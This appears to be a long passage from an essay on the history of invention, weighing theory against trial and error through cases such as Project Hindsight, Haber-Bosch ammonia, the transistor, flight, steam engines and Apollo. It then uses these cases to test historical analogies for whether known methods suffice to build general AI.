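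Scientists objected loudly. Physics Today's *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study* reported that federal officials, too, doubted whether the results had any direct bearing on the usefulness of basic research in general. The National Science Foundation replied formally with *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), a study carried out by a research institute in Chicago. It covers five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memories) and matrix isolation, a way of trapping reactive molecules in frozen gas so chemists can study them.

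An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) compares the two studies. The TRACES researchers traced events back as far as the 1850s, and about 70 per cent of the events they recorded were "non-mission" research, their term for work done without special regard for its use. Their history of ferrites, for example, begins with crystal chemistry in 1895. It then covers work on ceramics, telecommunications and the theory of magnetism, with gaps of many years, and ends in the early 1950s, when computer makers began to use the material.

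| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| **Cases** | 20 weapons and other military equipment | 5 new civilian technologies |
| **Earliest events** | Generally 1945 for technology, 1935 for science | 1850s |
| **Latest events** | Development of the new weapon | First introduction of the innovation |
| **Share from undirected or non-mission research** | 0.3 per cent | About 70 per cent |

### Why the counts disagree

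Critics of Hindsight mostly blamed its short time window, whose effect can be checked against the TRACES figures. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 70 per cent of the non-mission events in TRACES had happened at least twenty years before the innovation, compared with 38 per cent of the mission-oriented ones.

Suppose TRACES had recorded 100 events, 70 of them non-mission, and its researchers had looked back only twenty years. They would have kept 30 per cent of the non-mission events, which is 21. If development work came no earlier than mission-oriented research, they would also have kept at least 62 per cent of the other 30 events, or about 19, and at most all 30. Non-mission research would then account for between 41 and 53 per cent of the total. A short window therefore lowers its share considerably, but not to anywhere near 0.3 per cent.

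Much of the remaining gap must come from the cases and the definitions. TRACES stopped counting when an innovation first appeared, while Hindsight counted the work of improving things that already existed. About 60 per cent of the events for the second Minuteman missile happened after its development had begun. Hindsight also counted an event only if somebody could trace it to a particular new component, so it left out general knowledge that every designer used.

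The two studies also classified research differently. A table in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine suggests that creating a new material could have been non-mission research for TRACES but was technology for Hindsight. Hindsight classified all eight of its events in the history of the transistor as directed research because they took place at Bell Telephone Laboratories, which had practical aims. By that standard, a physicist who studied the surface of a crystal out of curiosity would have been doing undirected science at a university but directed science at Bell.

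Hindsight's teams also gave every event the same weight, so the transistor counted the same as a better weld. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering defended this by pointing out that a transistor would be little use in a missile whose other components were still large and heavy. This shows that a missile needs all its parts, but not that the parts were equally hard to invent, or that engineers could have found a substitute for each one just as easily if its inventor had failed.

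Both sponsors had an interest in the answer. The Defense Department wanted to justify its own research programmes, and the NSF paid for the kind of research that TRACES favoured. Before Hindsight's first results were published, the NSF and the White House science office saw a draft concluding that recent undirected science had contributed very little. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, the published version said instead that science had contributed most when it was "oriented".

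Still, the Hindsight figures were not arbitrary. Two teams studied the same torpedo separately, and although one found almost 40 per cent more events, their findings on sources of funding, costs and types of organisation were much the same. People who follow the same rules get similar results, though reasonable people can disagree about which rules to use.

Both studies sorted research by its motive, so neither quite measured the role of theory, which is what Edisonians and Einsteinians dispute. Undirected research can consist entirely of experiments, and directed research can be highly theoretical. For example, mathematicians developed a theory of filters because radar engineers could not extract enough information from their signals. Hindsight described much recent science of this kind as a "mop-up" effort, in which engineers already had a working technology and scientists then explained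 it well enough for the engineers to improve it.

Science also helps inventors in ways that a count of ideas will miss. The Harvard physicist and policy scholar Harvey Brooks listed six in *The relationship between science and technology*, including methods for judging whether a design is feasible and laboratory instruments that industry later adopts. Hindsight itself argued that undirected research had been most useful through the training of scientists and engineers. It added that if it had counted each use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law, the total would have been far larger than its 710 events.

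### What engineers know

Other historians stopped counting and looked at what engineers knew. Edwin Layton argued in "Technology as Knowledge" (1974) that technology is a distinct body of knowledge, with its own journals, schools and standards, and that "applied science" is a poor name for it. Engineers need different facts from scientists because they want to design something that will do a job rather than explain how something behaves.

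James Francis, an engineer in Lowell, Massachusetts, whose work Layton studied, provides a good test. In the 1850s the mills of Lowell paid for the water that drove their machines, so Francis needed to measure how much each one took. He let the water run over a wall with a notch in it and measured the height H of the water above the notch. In theory, water at depth h below the surface leaves at a speed of √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Adding up the flow at every depth gives

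flow per unit of width = ⅔√(2g) × H^(3/2)

But the stream contracts as it passes over the edge, and Francis found that the real flow was only about 62 per cent of the theoretical value. He kept the power of 3/2, replaced the constant with a measured one, and stated the range of depths over which the formula was reliable. The theory alone would have led a mill owner to overestimate the flow by about 60 per cent, but finding the shape of the curve without it would have taken many more measurements.

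Layton's claim passes this test because Francis's formula was an empirical regularity whose form came from theory, rather than a deduction from physics or a craftsman's rule of thumb.

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, explained how engineers produce such knowledge in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). One of his main examples is the propeller tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley began at Stanford University in 1916. Existing theory could not predict a propeller's performance accurately enough for design, so Durand chose five blade features to vary, including width and pitch (the angle at which the blades bite into the air). Using three values for pitch and two for each other feature gave 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 propellers, and he tested a model of each in a wind tunnel. Vincenti calls this method **parameter variation**. Designers could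 look up the results and choose a propeller without understanding the airflow in detail.

Durand did rely on one piece of theory to apply his results to larger propellers. If friction and air compression have little effect, two propellers of the same shape behave alike when they have the same ratio V/nD, where V is the air speed, n the turns per second and D the diameter. A three-metre propeller turning 25 times a second and flying at 50 metres per second has a ratio of 50/(25 × 3), or 0.67. A one-metre model turning at the same rate needs a wind of 16.7 metres per second to match it. At the same ratio, thrust is proportional to n²D⁴, so the full-sized propeller produces 3⁴, or 81, times the thrust of the model.

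Durand used theory to make his trials cheaper and to know which results would still hold at full size. In the linear model, he would instead have derived the best propeller from theory.

### Techniques that nobody understands

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, puts more weight on understanding. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002) he calls the knowledge of nature behind a technique its **epistemic base**. People can find a technique by luck or persistence even when this base is very narrow, but Mokyr argues that such techniques soon stop improving. Someone who doesn't know why a process works can't tell which changes are worth trying, or whether it will still work under new conditions.

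One of Mokyr's cases is canned food. Nicolas Appert, a French confectioner, learned around 1800 to preserve food by sealing it in glass and heating it in boiling water. Chemists thought the method worked because it kept out air. Louis Pasteur's work in the 1860s suggested that it actually worked because the heat killed microbes, but canners still did not know how long to heat each food, and cans went on spoiling. In the 1890s two researchers in Boston, Samuel Prescott and William Underwood, found that spoiled cans contained bacteria that could survive boiling, and measured how long the heat took to reach the middle of a can.

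The case supports Mokyr, though not perfectly. By the 1870s canners had learned, without any help from bacteriology, to heat cans above the normal boiling point of water, which saved hours.

The sugar beet is a harder case for Mokyr. At the start of the nineteenth century, beets contained about 6 per cent sugar. Breeders tested the juice of individual beets and grew seed from the sweetest ones, year after year. They had more than doubled the sugar content by the end of the century, before biologists rediscovered Mendel's laws of heredity in 1900. The breeders could measure what they wanted quickly, and each generation began from the best of the last. A canner, by contrast, had to wait weeks to learn that a batch had spoiled, and even then could not see why. Mokyr's rule therefore seems to hold best where feedback is slow or hard to interpret. When feedback is fast and accurate, people can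 keep making gains for a long time without understanding why their methods work.

### Seeing a limit in advance

Scientific theory can also imply that a technology that still works, and may even be improving, will fail or work badly under some future conditions, or that something very different would work much better. Edward Constant called this a **presumptive anomaly** in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980).

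Constant's case is the jet engine. In the late 1920s propeller aircraft were getting faster every year, and their record gave no reason to abandon them. But aerodynamic theory implied that a well-streamlined aircraft could fly at close to the speed of sound, where propellers would be inefficient. The tip of a propeller moves forwards with the aircraft while circling. If the aircraft flies at 220 metres per second and the tip circles at 270, the tip's speed through the air is √(220² + 270²), or about 348 metres per second. Sound travels at about 300 metres per second at high altitude, and beyond that speed shock waves form on the blades and waste much of the engine's power. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany started work on jets years before propeller aircraft reached this limit. They and their colleagues then needed years of trials to make combustion steady and to find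 metals that could stand the heat.

Predicted limits can also be wrong. Chipmakers print circuits on silicon with light, and engineers repeatedly calculated that they would soon reach the smallest details that light could print. Rebecca Henderson showed in a 1995 study that the industry kept passing these limits. The calculations had treated several things as fixed that engineers could change, such as the quality of lenses and of the light-sensitive coating. Constant's idea gives Einsteinians a respectable way to argue that a still-successful technology will fail, but they need to say what the limit is and why refinement can't overcome it.

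### Ammonia

In the early twentieth century, chemists wanted to make ammonia for fertiliser from hydrogen and from nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. The reaction is

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The reaction that makes ammonia runs in both directions and settles at an equilibrium, where ammonia forms as fast as it breaks up. Thermodynamics, the theory of heat and energy, shows where this equilibrium lies. The reaction gives off heat, so a lower temperature favours ammonia. It also turns four molecules of gas into two, so a higher pressure does too.

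The effect of pressure follows from a short calculation. At a given temperature, the quantity

K = p(NH₃)² / (p(N₂) × p(H₂)³)

is constant at equilibrium, where each p is the pressure that one gas contributes. If a chemist squeezes the mixture until every pressure is 200 times higher, the top of the fraction grows by 200² and the bottom by 200⁴. To bring K back to its old value, the proportion of ammonia must rise about 200 times, as long as it remains small. At 600 °C and normal pressure, the mixture contains about 0.05 per cent ammonia at equilibrium. At 200 times normal pressure this rule gives 10 per cent, and the real figure is about 8 per cent, because some of the nitrogen and hydrogen has gone. That is enough for a factory, which can remove the ammonia and send the remaining gas round again.

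Fritz Haber, a German chemist, measured these equilibria from 1904 onwards. A public dispute with Walther Nernst, whose new theorem about heat implied even lower yields, led him to measure them again at higher pressure. By then Haber knew what conditions he needed. But at temperatures low enough for a good yield, the reaction was too slow to be useful without a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. He could not use thermodynamics to choose one, because a catalyst does not move the equilibrium. In 1909 he found that osmium worked and demonstrated the process to the chemical company BASF.

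Osmium was far too rare for industrial use. At BASF, Alwin Mittasch built small reactors that each needed only about two grams of catalyst, and ran many of them side by side. Within a few years his staff had tested some 2,500 substances in about 6,500 trials. Early on, a lump of Swedish iron ore worked much better than pure iron. Mittasch guessed that impurities were responsible and began to add them on purpose. He arrived at a catalyst of iron with small amounts of other substances, including aluminium oxide and potassium compounds. BASF opened its first ammonia factory in 1913.

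Ammonia makers still use catalysts very like Mittasch's. Decades later, Gerhard Ertl explained what happens on the iron surface, and he won a Nobel prize in 2007 for his work on such reactions, but this did not produce a greatly superior catalyst. Theory therefore mattered a great deal in showing that a good catalyst would be worth having, but little in finding out what it should be made of. Without the equilibrium calculations, Mittasch's staff could have tested thousands of substances at normal pressure and found none that justified building a plant.

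### The transistor

Theory played a larger part in the invention of the transistor. Managers at Bell Telephone Laboratories wanted a replacement for the vacuum tube, which amplified telephone signals but used a lot of power and wore out. Quantum mechanics gave them a reason to consider semiconductors, materials such as silicon and germanium that conduct electricity better than glass but worse than metal. The British physicist Alan Wilson had used quantum mechanics to explain these materials in 1931.

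In 1945 William Shockley, a physicist at Bell, used the theory to design an amplifier. A voltage on a metal plate was supposed to draw charge into a thin layer of semiconductor next to it, so that more current could flow through the layer. His calculations predicted a large effect, but the experiments showed almost none. The next year his colleague John Bardeen proposed that electrons trapped at the semiconductor's surface were shielding the inside from the voltage.

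Bardeen and the experimenter Walter Brattain spent much of the next two years studying such surfaces. In December 1947 they pressed two gold contacts, about a twentieth of a millimetre apart, onto a piece of germanium, and the device amplified a signal. One contact was putting positive charges into the germanium and the other was collecting them, which was not the mechanism Shockley had intended. Within weeks Shockley used this discovery to design a different transistor on paper, but Bell could not make good ones until its chemists and metallurgists learned to grow suitable crystals. A practical version of his original idea followed only around 1960, after other researchers at Bell found that a layer of oxide would neutralise the trapped charges.

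Bardeen and Brattain would hardly have known what to test without a theory of semiconductors, and the Hindsight report itself says that people ignorant of wave mechanics were unlikely to have invented the transistor. But nobody deduced the first working device from that theory. Bardeen and Brattain used theory to get from a failed experiment to a new question about surfaces, and Mittasch never used theory in this way.

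### Checks on an analogy with the past

Using such a story to predict the future of AI risks selection bias, because most histories of invention are about successes. Hindsight's teams studied only research that had ended up in a weapon, so they could not say how often similar research had led nowhere. Mittasch's search is famous because it worked, but the failed attempts to make ammonia before Haber are not well known. One was by Henry Le Chatelier, who had stated the rule about pressure and gave up in 1901 after an explosion. To find out how often trial or theory succeeds, a historian would have to collect the failures as well.

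Histories of research also favor famous successes. Edgerton (2008) points out that the usual histories of academic research concentrate on particle physics and molecular biology, because people associate these fields with the most celebrated technologies. They hardly mention engineering, medicine or chemistry, even though chemistry was the largest academic science for most of the twentieth century.

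Another problem is that people decide afterwards which step was the breakthrough. For ammonia, it could be Haber's measurements, his demonstration with osmium, Mittasch's catalyst, or the steel reactor that Carl Bosch designed at BASF to hold hot hydrogen at high pressure. Science News' *What made the last century's great innovations possible?* treats Haber's process as the invention and credits the industrial effort that followed with changing farming. An Einsteinian can choose the measurements and an Edisonian the catalyst, and both accounts will be true. A fair comparison requires defining "breakthrough" before looking at the cases.

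Historians also compare trials by the resources they used and how much they revealed. Mittasch could run thousands of failed trials because each used two grams of material, and a small sample behaved much as a large one would. Durand could use scale models because he knew how to convert their results to full size. AI researchers can train small models cheaply, but training a large one costs a great deal. The search for an ammonia catalyst is therefore a good analogy only for improvements that carry over from small models to large ones.

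The goal matters just as much. In Project Hindsight, more than 85 per cent of the technological events came after somebody with a practical need had defined the problem. A search can also only improve what the searchers can measure. Mittasch measured the percentage of ammonia in a stream of gas, and the beet breeders measured sugar. AI researchers can measure a model's error in predicting the next word just as precisely, or count how many programming tasks it completes, but they have no such measure for general AI because they don't agree on what it is.

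## The historical analogies used for AI, tested one by one

People arguing about AI compare it with aeroplanes, steam engines, alchemy, the atomic bomb and the Moon landings, but rarely mention ammonia. They sometimes draw opposite conclusions from the same story. In *Ways to think about AGI*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans suggests that people make these comparisons because nobody is sure what general AI is, and they would know what to expect if it resembled something familiar.

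The same five questions help test each comparison: did the builders have a theory beforehand, could they easily tell that they had succeeded, did a working example exist in nature, what was lost with each failure, and did later improvement need theory?

### Powered flight

Both sides of the dispute over whether AI should imitate the brain cite the Wright brothers. In a talk abstract published by Auburn University (2019), the computer scientist Kenneth Ford writes that would-be aviators copied birds, whereas the Wrights asked about lift and stability. *Brains Planes Blimps and Algorithms* draws the opposite lesson, because the Wrights spent so much time studying birds. Both views are partly right. Wilbur Wright noticed that buzzards keep their balance by twisting their wingtips, and the brothers built this into their gliders but ignored flapping and feathers.

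The Wrights began with the theory that existed. According to *The Wright Brothers*, they collected everything in print and then built gliders to test the figures of Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pilot, and others. Engineers calculated lift with the formula

L = k × S × V² × C

where S is the wing area, V is the air speed, C is a number from Lilienthal's tables that depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant for the pressure of moving air. In pounds, square feet and miles per hour, the usual value of k was 0.005.

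The Wrights' 1901 glider had 290 square feet of wing and weighed about 240 pounds with a pilot. At 20 miles per hour, with k at 0.005 and C at 0.5, the formula gives 0.005 × 290 × 400 × 0.5, or 290 pounds of lift, which is enough to fly. But the brothers later worked out that k was only about 0.0033, which gives 191 pounds, too little to lift the glider and pilot.

Disappointed by that glider, they built a wind tunnel out of a wooden box and a fan, tested up to two hundred small metal wings in it, and drew up their own tables. Long, narrow wings did best. Their next glider flew well, and in December 1903 they flew with an engine. Durand later used much the same method on propellers. Mathematicians were only then working out why a wing lifts, and the Wrights did not use their results, though later designers did. In 1918 Ludwig Prandtl published a theory that let designers calculate how much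 drag a wing of a given shape would cause.

Failures did little damage as long as the Wrights tested models or glided low over sand. Otherwise, a failure could be fatal. Lilienthal died after a crash in 1896.

Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, uses flight to defend something close to the Edisonian view. His data on old engines show that their power per unit of weight rose until it matched bird muscle at about the time the Wrights flew. He concludes that the decade of the first flight depended on engines, though insight determined who achieved it. He suggests that general AI may similarly follow within a few years once developers can train brain-sized networks for as long as a human lifetime.

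Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution and the Wrights' main American rival, had an engine with about four times as much power per pound as theirs. His aircraft fell into the Potomac River twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights succeeded. A good engine was not enough, but Kokotajlo would expect two teams to make serious attempts in the same season if engines had just become good enough. He rightly calls the precedent weak evidence, because it is a single case. The analogy is also limited because physics explains why engine power matters to an aeroplane, while nobody has derived from principles how large a network general AI would need.

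Kokotajlo's other argument is stronger. Critics often list things that brains do and neural networks do not, such as learning from very little data. Someone in 1895 could have made a similar list for birds, such as soaring for hours and using little energy, but aeroplanes turned out not to need most of those features. He therefore asks critics to show that a missing feature is necessary and that researchers will not find it soon.

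The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, accepts the comparison with flight but reaches the opposite conclusion. He compares neural networks to aeroplanes and writes that they will change the world as much as aeroplanes did, but he compares achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. Better wings will not get anyone there, he argues, because the journey requires rockets, which work on different principles.

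This analogy illustrates the Einsteinian view clearly, but it is hardly an argument for it. Wings and propellers need air, so a physicist in 1903 could have explained why no aeroplane would ever reach the Moon. Brooks does not identify a comparable obstacle for AI. He admits that he held the belief before he found the analogy.

### The steam engine

After Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy in a 2017 speech, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the telescope, steam engine, aeroplane, radio and computer all came before their theories. He writes that faulting AI researchers for lacking a theory is "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz". He thinks inventions naturally come first because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has become useful.

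Thomas Newcomen built the first successful steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824. But Newcomen's engine relied on atmospheric pressure, which natural philosophers had discovered in the previous century. Steam condensed in the cylinder, leaving a vacuum, and the atmosphere pushed the piston into it. The University of Houston's *Mysterious Heat* describes the engine and the science of heat as developing in parallel, with neither well established until after 1850.

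People disagree about whether Watt's improvement to the steam engine came from theory. In the 1760s he greatly reduced the engine's fuel use by condensing the steam in a separate vessel. His friend Joseph Black, a chemist, had recently measured how much heat it takes to turn water into steam, and some people credit Black's theory with the invention. Watt denied this, though he said he had learned from Black how to reason and experiment. So he had measurements and a sound experimental method to work from, but no theory of engines.

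Steam engineers then made large gains without a theory. From 1811 a monthly bulletin in Cornwall printed how much water each mine's engine raised per bushel of coal. Mine owners could see whose engine was best and copy it, and average performance more than tripled by the mid-1840s. AI researchers do much the same when they publish scores on shared tests.

What the Cornish engineers could not learn from such a list was how far improvement could go. Carnot's theory, in its modern form, sets a limit on the share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

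1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, the limit is 1 − 313/373, or 16 per cent. Raising the steam to 180 °C lifts it to 31 per cent. Cornish engineers had already found by trial that hotter, higher-pressure steam saved coal. But the formula also applies to engines that nobody has built, and Rudolf Diesel started from it when he designed his engine in the 1890s.

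LeCun's historical account therefore holds for the early steam engine, where experiment came well before an adequate theory. It does not imply that known methods are enough, and he does not believe they are. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he argues for a different design from today's language models.

### Alchemy

The physicist Robbert Dijkgraaf defended the comparison of AI with alchemy in *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge*, published in Quanta Magazine in October 2021. He argued that knowledge can flow "uphill", from practice to principle. People improved the shapes of ships for thousands of years before anyone wrote the equations of fluid motion, and alchemy was a useful and perhaps necessary forerunner of chemistry. He hoped that tinkering with AI would lead to deeper understanding in the same way, but he also warned that alchemy had "overpromised and underdelivered".

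Alchemists are a poor example of people working without theory, because many of them believed that every metal consists of mercury and sulphur in some proportion, and that changing the proportion would turn lead into gold. The historians William Newman and Lawrence Principe have shown that alchemists planned experiments around such ideas and weighed their materials with care. They could also tell whether they had succeeded, because goldsmiths knew how to test for gold. They failed because the theory was wrong. A lead atom has 82 protons and a gold atom has 79, and no chemical reaction changes the number of protons in an atom.

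Yet alchemists did make useful discoveries. One found phosphorus while looking for gold in urine, and another, whom the ruler of Saxony had locked up to make gold, helped to discover how to make porcelain. An Einsteinian can take the analogy further than Dijkgraaf did, because alchemists steadily produced useful results for centuries and none of these meant they were any closer to making gold.

The analogy is weak for the Einsteinian because proving theorems, writing software and holding a conversation are parts of general intelligence by almost any definition, while phosphorus and porcelain are not parts of gold. Success at these tasks is therefore better evidence of progress toward general intelligence than porcelain was of the alchemists' progress toward gold. It doesn't show whether the same methods will produce the remaining parts.

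### The fission bomb

*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, by Martin and Halina, a historian of physics and a philosopher of science, responds to the common calls for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. It points out that physicists had worked out the principles before the project began in 1942, that the goal was well defined, and that everyone knew the project had succeeded once the first bomb went off. None of this holds for general AI. The paper adds that war and exile had gathered many of the world's experts in one country, that the government spent about 30 billion dollars in today's money, and that fear of a German bomb motivated everyone involved.

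Theory had to come first for the atomic bomb because trials with ordinary explosives would not have revealed what was possible. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, more neutrons come out. If each split causes two more, then after eighty doublings the last round alone splits 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, nuclei. That many nuclei make up roughly half a kilogram of uranium, and the whole process takes about a millionth of a second. If the lump is too small, most neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. No one knew of a natural example, and uranium was too scarce for builders to find the right amount by trial and error.

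Even so, Martin and Halina go too far when they say that the hard scientific work was over by 1942. The introduction to the technical history *Critical Assembly*, quoted in *Building the Gadget* (2017), stresses the many gaps that remained in the science and recalls that at first nobody knew whether a bomb was possible. In 1944, physicists at Los Alamos confirmed that plutonium from reactors splits spontaneously too often for the design they had planned, in which a gun fires one piece into another. They had to learn to crush a ball of plutonium evenly with explosives instead. The official abstract of *Critical Assembly* lists trial and error among the laboratory's methods, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* calls the effort as much a triumph of engineering as of science.

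People remember the atomic bomb as a triumph of physics partly because of censorship. *The Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2017) explains that the American government released an official history within days of the bombing of Nagasaki. That history emphasized physics because basic physics was easier to declassify than chemistry or engineering, and because its author and editor were physicists, who found physics the most interesting part. Yet in August 1944, the Los Alamos divisions named for experimental and theoretical physics held only about a fifth of the laboratory's staff. Wellerstein does not dismiss the physics story, because nuclear fission distinguishes the atomic bomb from every earlier weapon.

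Martin and Halina warned in 2019 that a crash programme would be a much riskier investment where nobody understood the principles, but heavy spending on AI has since produced enormous progress without a theory of intelligence. A February 2026 Econlib essay instead uses the Manhattan Project to explain why people underestimated AI. They did not foresee how much money would go into it, just as people had doubted the bomb because of its cost. The essay notes that private investment in the United States could exceed 100 billion dollars a year, though it expresses doubt that scaling alone will be enough.

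### Apollo

Evans prefers to compare AI with the Moon landings, because the Apollo engineers had the kind of theory that AI lacks. He wrote in May 2024 that they had a theory of gravity and a theory of rockets. They knew how far they had to go, how to model the pressures inside an engine, and what would happen if they made a rocket 25 per cent bigger. AI developers keep building larger models without knowing how large they can get or how far away the goal is.

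He is right about the distance. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the basic equation in 1903:

change in speed = u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass with fuel and m₁ is its mass without. Engineers could calculate the ratio of these masses before they had built anything. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air. If a kerosene engine has an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second, a single-stage rocket must start out e^(9.4/3), or about 23, times as heavy as it ends up. NASA's *Stages to Saturn* (2023) reports that liquid hydrogen could improve engine performance by 40 per cent. That would raise the exhaust speed to 4.2 kilometres per second and lower the ratio to about 9.

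Evans is wrong about the engines. Each Moon rocket lifted off on five F-1 engines, which were many times as powerful as the earlier H-1. In both engines, a metal plate called the injector sprayed fuel and oxygen into the flame through small holes. Engineers tried to scale up the H-1's injector for the F-1 and failed completely. Violent oscillations started in the flame and did not stop until someone cut off the fuel. These oscillations destroyed an entire engine in June 1962 and two more later.

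Wernher von Braun, who ran the rocket programme, wrote that November that nobody adequately understood such oscillations, so the industry had adopted "almost a completely empirical approach". He complained that this was slow and expensive, and that a solution for one engine seldom worked on another. The engineers set off small bombs inside running engines to see whether the flame would settle down, which saved them hundreds of ordinary tests. Researchers at Princeton helped with theory. The changes that cured the problem included larger fuel holes and rearranged metal dividers across the injector, and in successful tests the flame recovered in less than a tenth of a second. NASA's engineers approved the design in January 1965. Two years later, a senior manager at the company that built the engine said the causes were still not completely understood.

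AI developers are in almost the opposite position. They can use scaling laws to estimate how much lower a larger model's prediction error will be, but they have no equation for how far they are from general AI.

### Carriages, and whether progress is smooth

Some people also argue that general AI needs a missing idea because inventors usually have to combine ideas from outside the leading technology. Nobody invented the aeroplane by gradually improving carriages, or the atomic bomb by tinkering with TNT. Proponents of this view contrast invention with evolution, in which small changes can lead almost anywhere as long as every intermediate form survives. They expect general AI to come from research that is now out of favour.

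The history is right, but the analogy's conclusion depends on which ancestor is chosen for the aeroplane. The aeroplane came from improving gliders, and its engine was related to those then replacing horses on the road. The two sides disagree about whether today's language models are more like carriages or gliders.

A common reply is that performance can rise steadily even when one technology replaces another. The new technology is often bad at first, and people adopt it once it is slightly better than the old one. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, found many technologies that began poorly. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable failed after three weeks. The atomic bomb was the clearest exception. Korzekwa cautions that his sample favours technologies that people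 already suspected of sudden jumps, and he thinks there is an even chance that at least one of his patterns is mostly wrong.

A deeper problem with asking whether progress was smooth is that almost any history can look smooth or abrupt. By Korzekwa's figures, the energy in a kilogram of explosive rose by 20 per cent in the century before 1945. The Nagasaki bomb released about 4,500 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. At 20 per cent a century, that gain would have taken about 4,600 years, so by this measure progress was extremely abrupt.

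But the physicists who built the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, measured their gradual approach to the same chain reaction. They stacked uranium and graphite in layers and counted neutrons. If each neutron leads on average to r more, one neutron produces a total of 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r). The total is 10 when r is 0.9 and 100 when r is 0.99, and it has no limit when r reaches 1. On a graph, the neutron count rises sharply over the last few layers. Enrico Fermi instead plotted the inverse of the count, which fell towards zero as the pile grew, so he could predict which layer would make the reaction sustain itself.

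We therefore learn little when someone calls progress smooth or sudden in hindsight, unless they chose the measure beforehand. Fermi knew which measure to choose because he had a theory.

### Which questions the analogies can inform

| Case | Theory beforehand? | Success easy to measure? | Example in nature? | Cost of a failure | Did later improvement need theory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flight** | Partial | Yes | Birds | Low for models, sometimes fatal for pilots | Increasingly |
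| **Steam engine** | Partial | Yes | No | Moderate | Not for decades |
| **Alchemy** | Yes, but wrong | Yes | Gold, but no known way of making it | Usually low | Yes |
| **Fission bomb** | Yes | Yes | None known | Very high | Yes |
| **Apollo** | Yes for the journey, little for engine stability | Yes | No | Very high | Partly |
| **General AI** | Partial | For many tasks, but not overall | The human brain | Low for small models, high for large ones | Unknown |

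The analogies are most useful on *understanding* and *source*. The steam engine shows that people can build a thing before they can explain it. The bomb shows that trial and error cannot replace theory when trials are scarce and near misses look like complete failures. AI research has been closer to steam and flight, because researchers can run many cheap experiments and see small gains. This is a fair reason to expect experiments to supply much of what is missing, but a weaker one for abilities that appear only in the largest models or that nobody knows how to measure.

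The analogies help little with the question of *size*, because the answer depends heavily on the measure and on where the historian starts the story. They don't help at all with *sufficiency*, because each one assumes an answer. Kokotajlo has to assume that neural networks can reach general AI when he compares them to aeroplanes, and Brooks has to assume that they can't when he compares general AI to the Moon. Only evidence about neural networks can show which of them is right.

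## The argument that known methods are enough

The usual Edisonian argument about neural networks themselves runs as follows:

1. General methods improve predictably when developers give them more compute.
2. Developers will keep getting more compute and will keep refining the methods that use it.
3. The improvement carries over to the abilities that make up general AI.
4. Therefore nobody needs a new theory to build it.

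Harry Law, a historian of science and former Google DeepMind researcher who writes the newsletter *Learning From Examples*, states the conclusion in the tagline of *Theory-Free Takeoff* (2026): "When you're building god, you don't need science". This conclusion rules out only the need for a theory, so an Edisonian can still expect more new ideas like the transformer, which nobody derived from a theory.

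### The Bitter Lesson

The most famous defence of general methods is Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton helped to found modern reinforcement learning and shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for that work. *The Bitter Lesson* argues that seventy years of AI research favour methods that can use more and more computation. If the available computation is fixed, researchers can improve a program only by adding human knowledge of the problem. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more of it becomes available. Methods that can use it then overtake the ones that rely on human knowledge.

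Most computer-chess researchers tried to program an understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching huge numbers of possible moves. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, when programs combined it with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs full of knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. In each case, Sutton wrote, built-in knowledge helped at first, then stopped helping and hindered further progress. The lesson is bitter because researchers were attached to the knowledge they had put in.

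The winning programs also contained human knowledge, though. Sutton mentions that neural networks for vision use convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. People chose this design because they knew that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks replied about a week later in *A Better Lesson*, noting that Sutton's argument suited a fashion among newcomers to AI, who preferred massive computing power to specially designed structures. Sutton's defenders can answer that convolution is a much smaller piece of knowledge than a hand-written program for finding edges, and that some later vision networks do without it. The lesson works better as a description of a trend towards building in less human knowledge than as a rule against building in any.

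A harder objection is that Sutton's examples all have a clear measure of success, such as winning a game or recognising a word. Trial and error also worked well on ammonia catalysts and sugar beets because success could be measured clearly. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks where the set of problems that search and learning can solve ends. That set has already turned out to be larger than Sutton expected. Sutton said in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had been surprised by how well neural networks handle language.

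Sutton wanted researchers to stop building in facts about space or objects and to build in only methods that can discover such facts. He did not write that they already had every method they needed, so someone can accept his argument and still think that one of those methods is missing.

### A formula for prediction error

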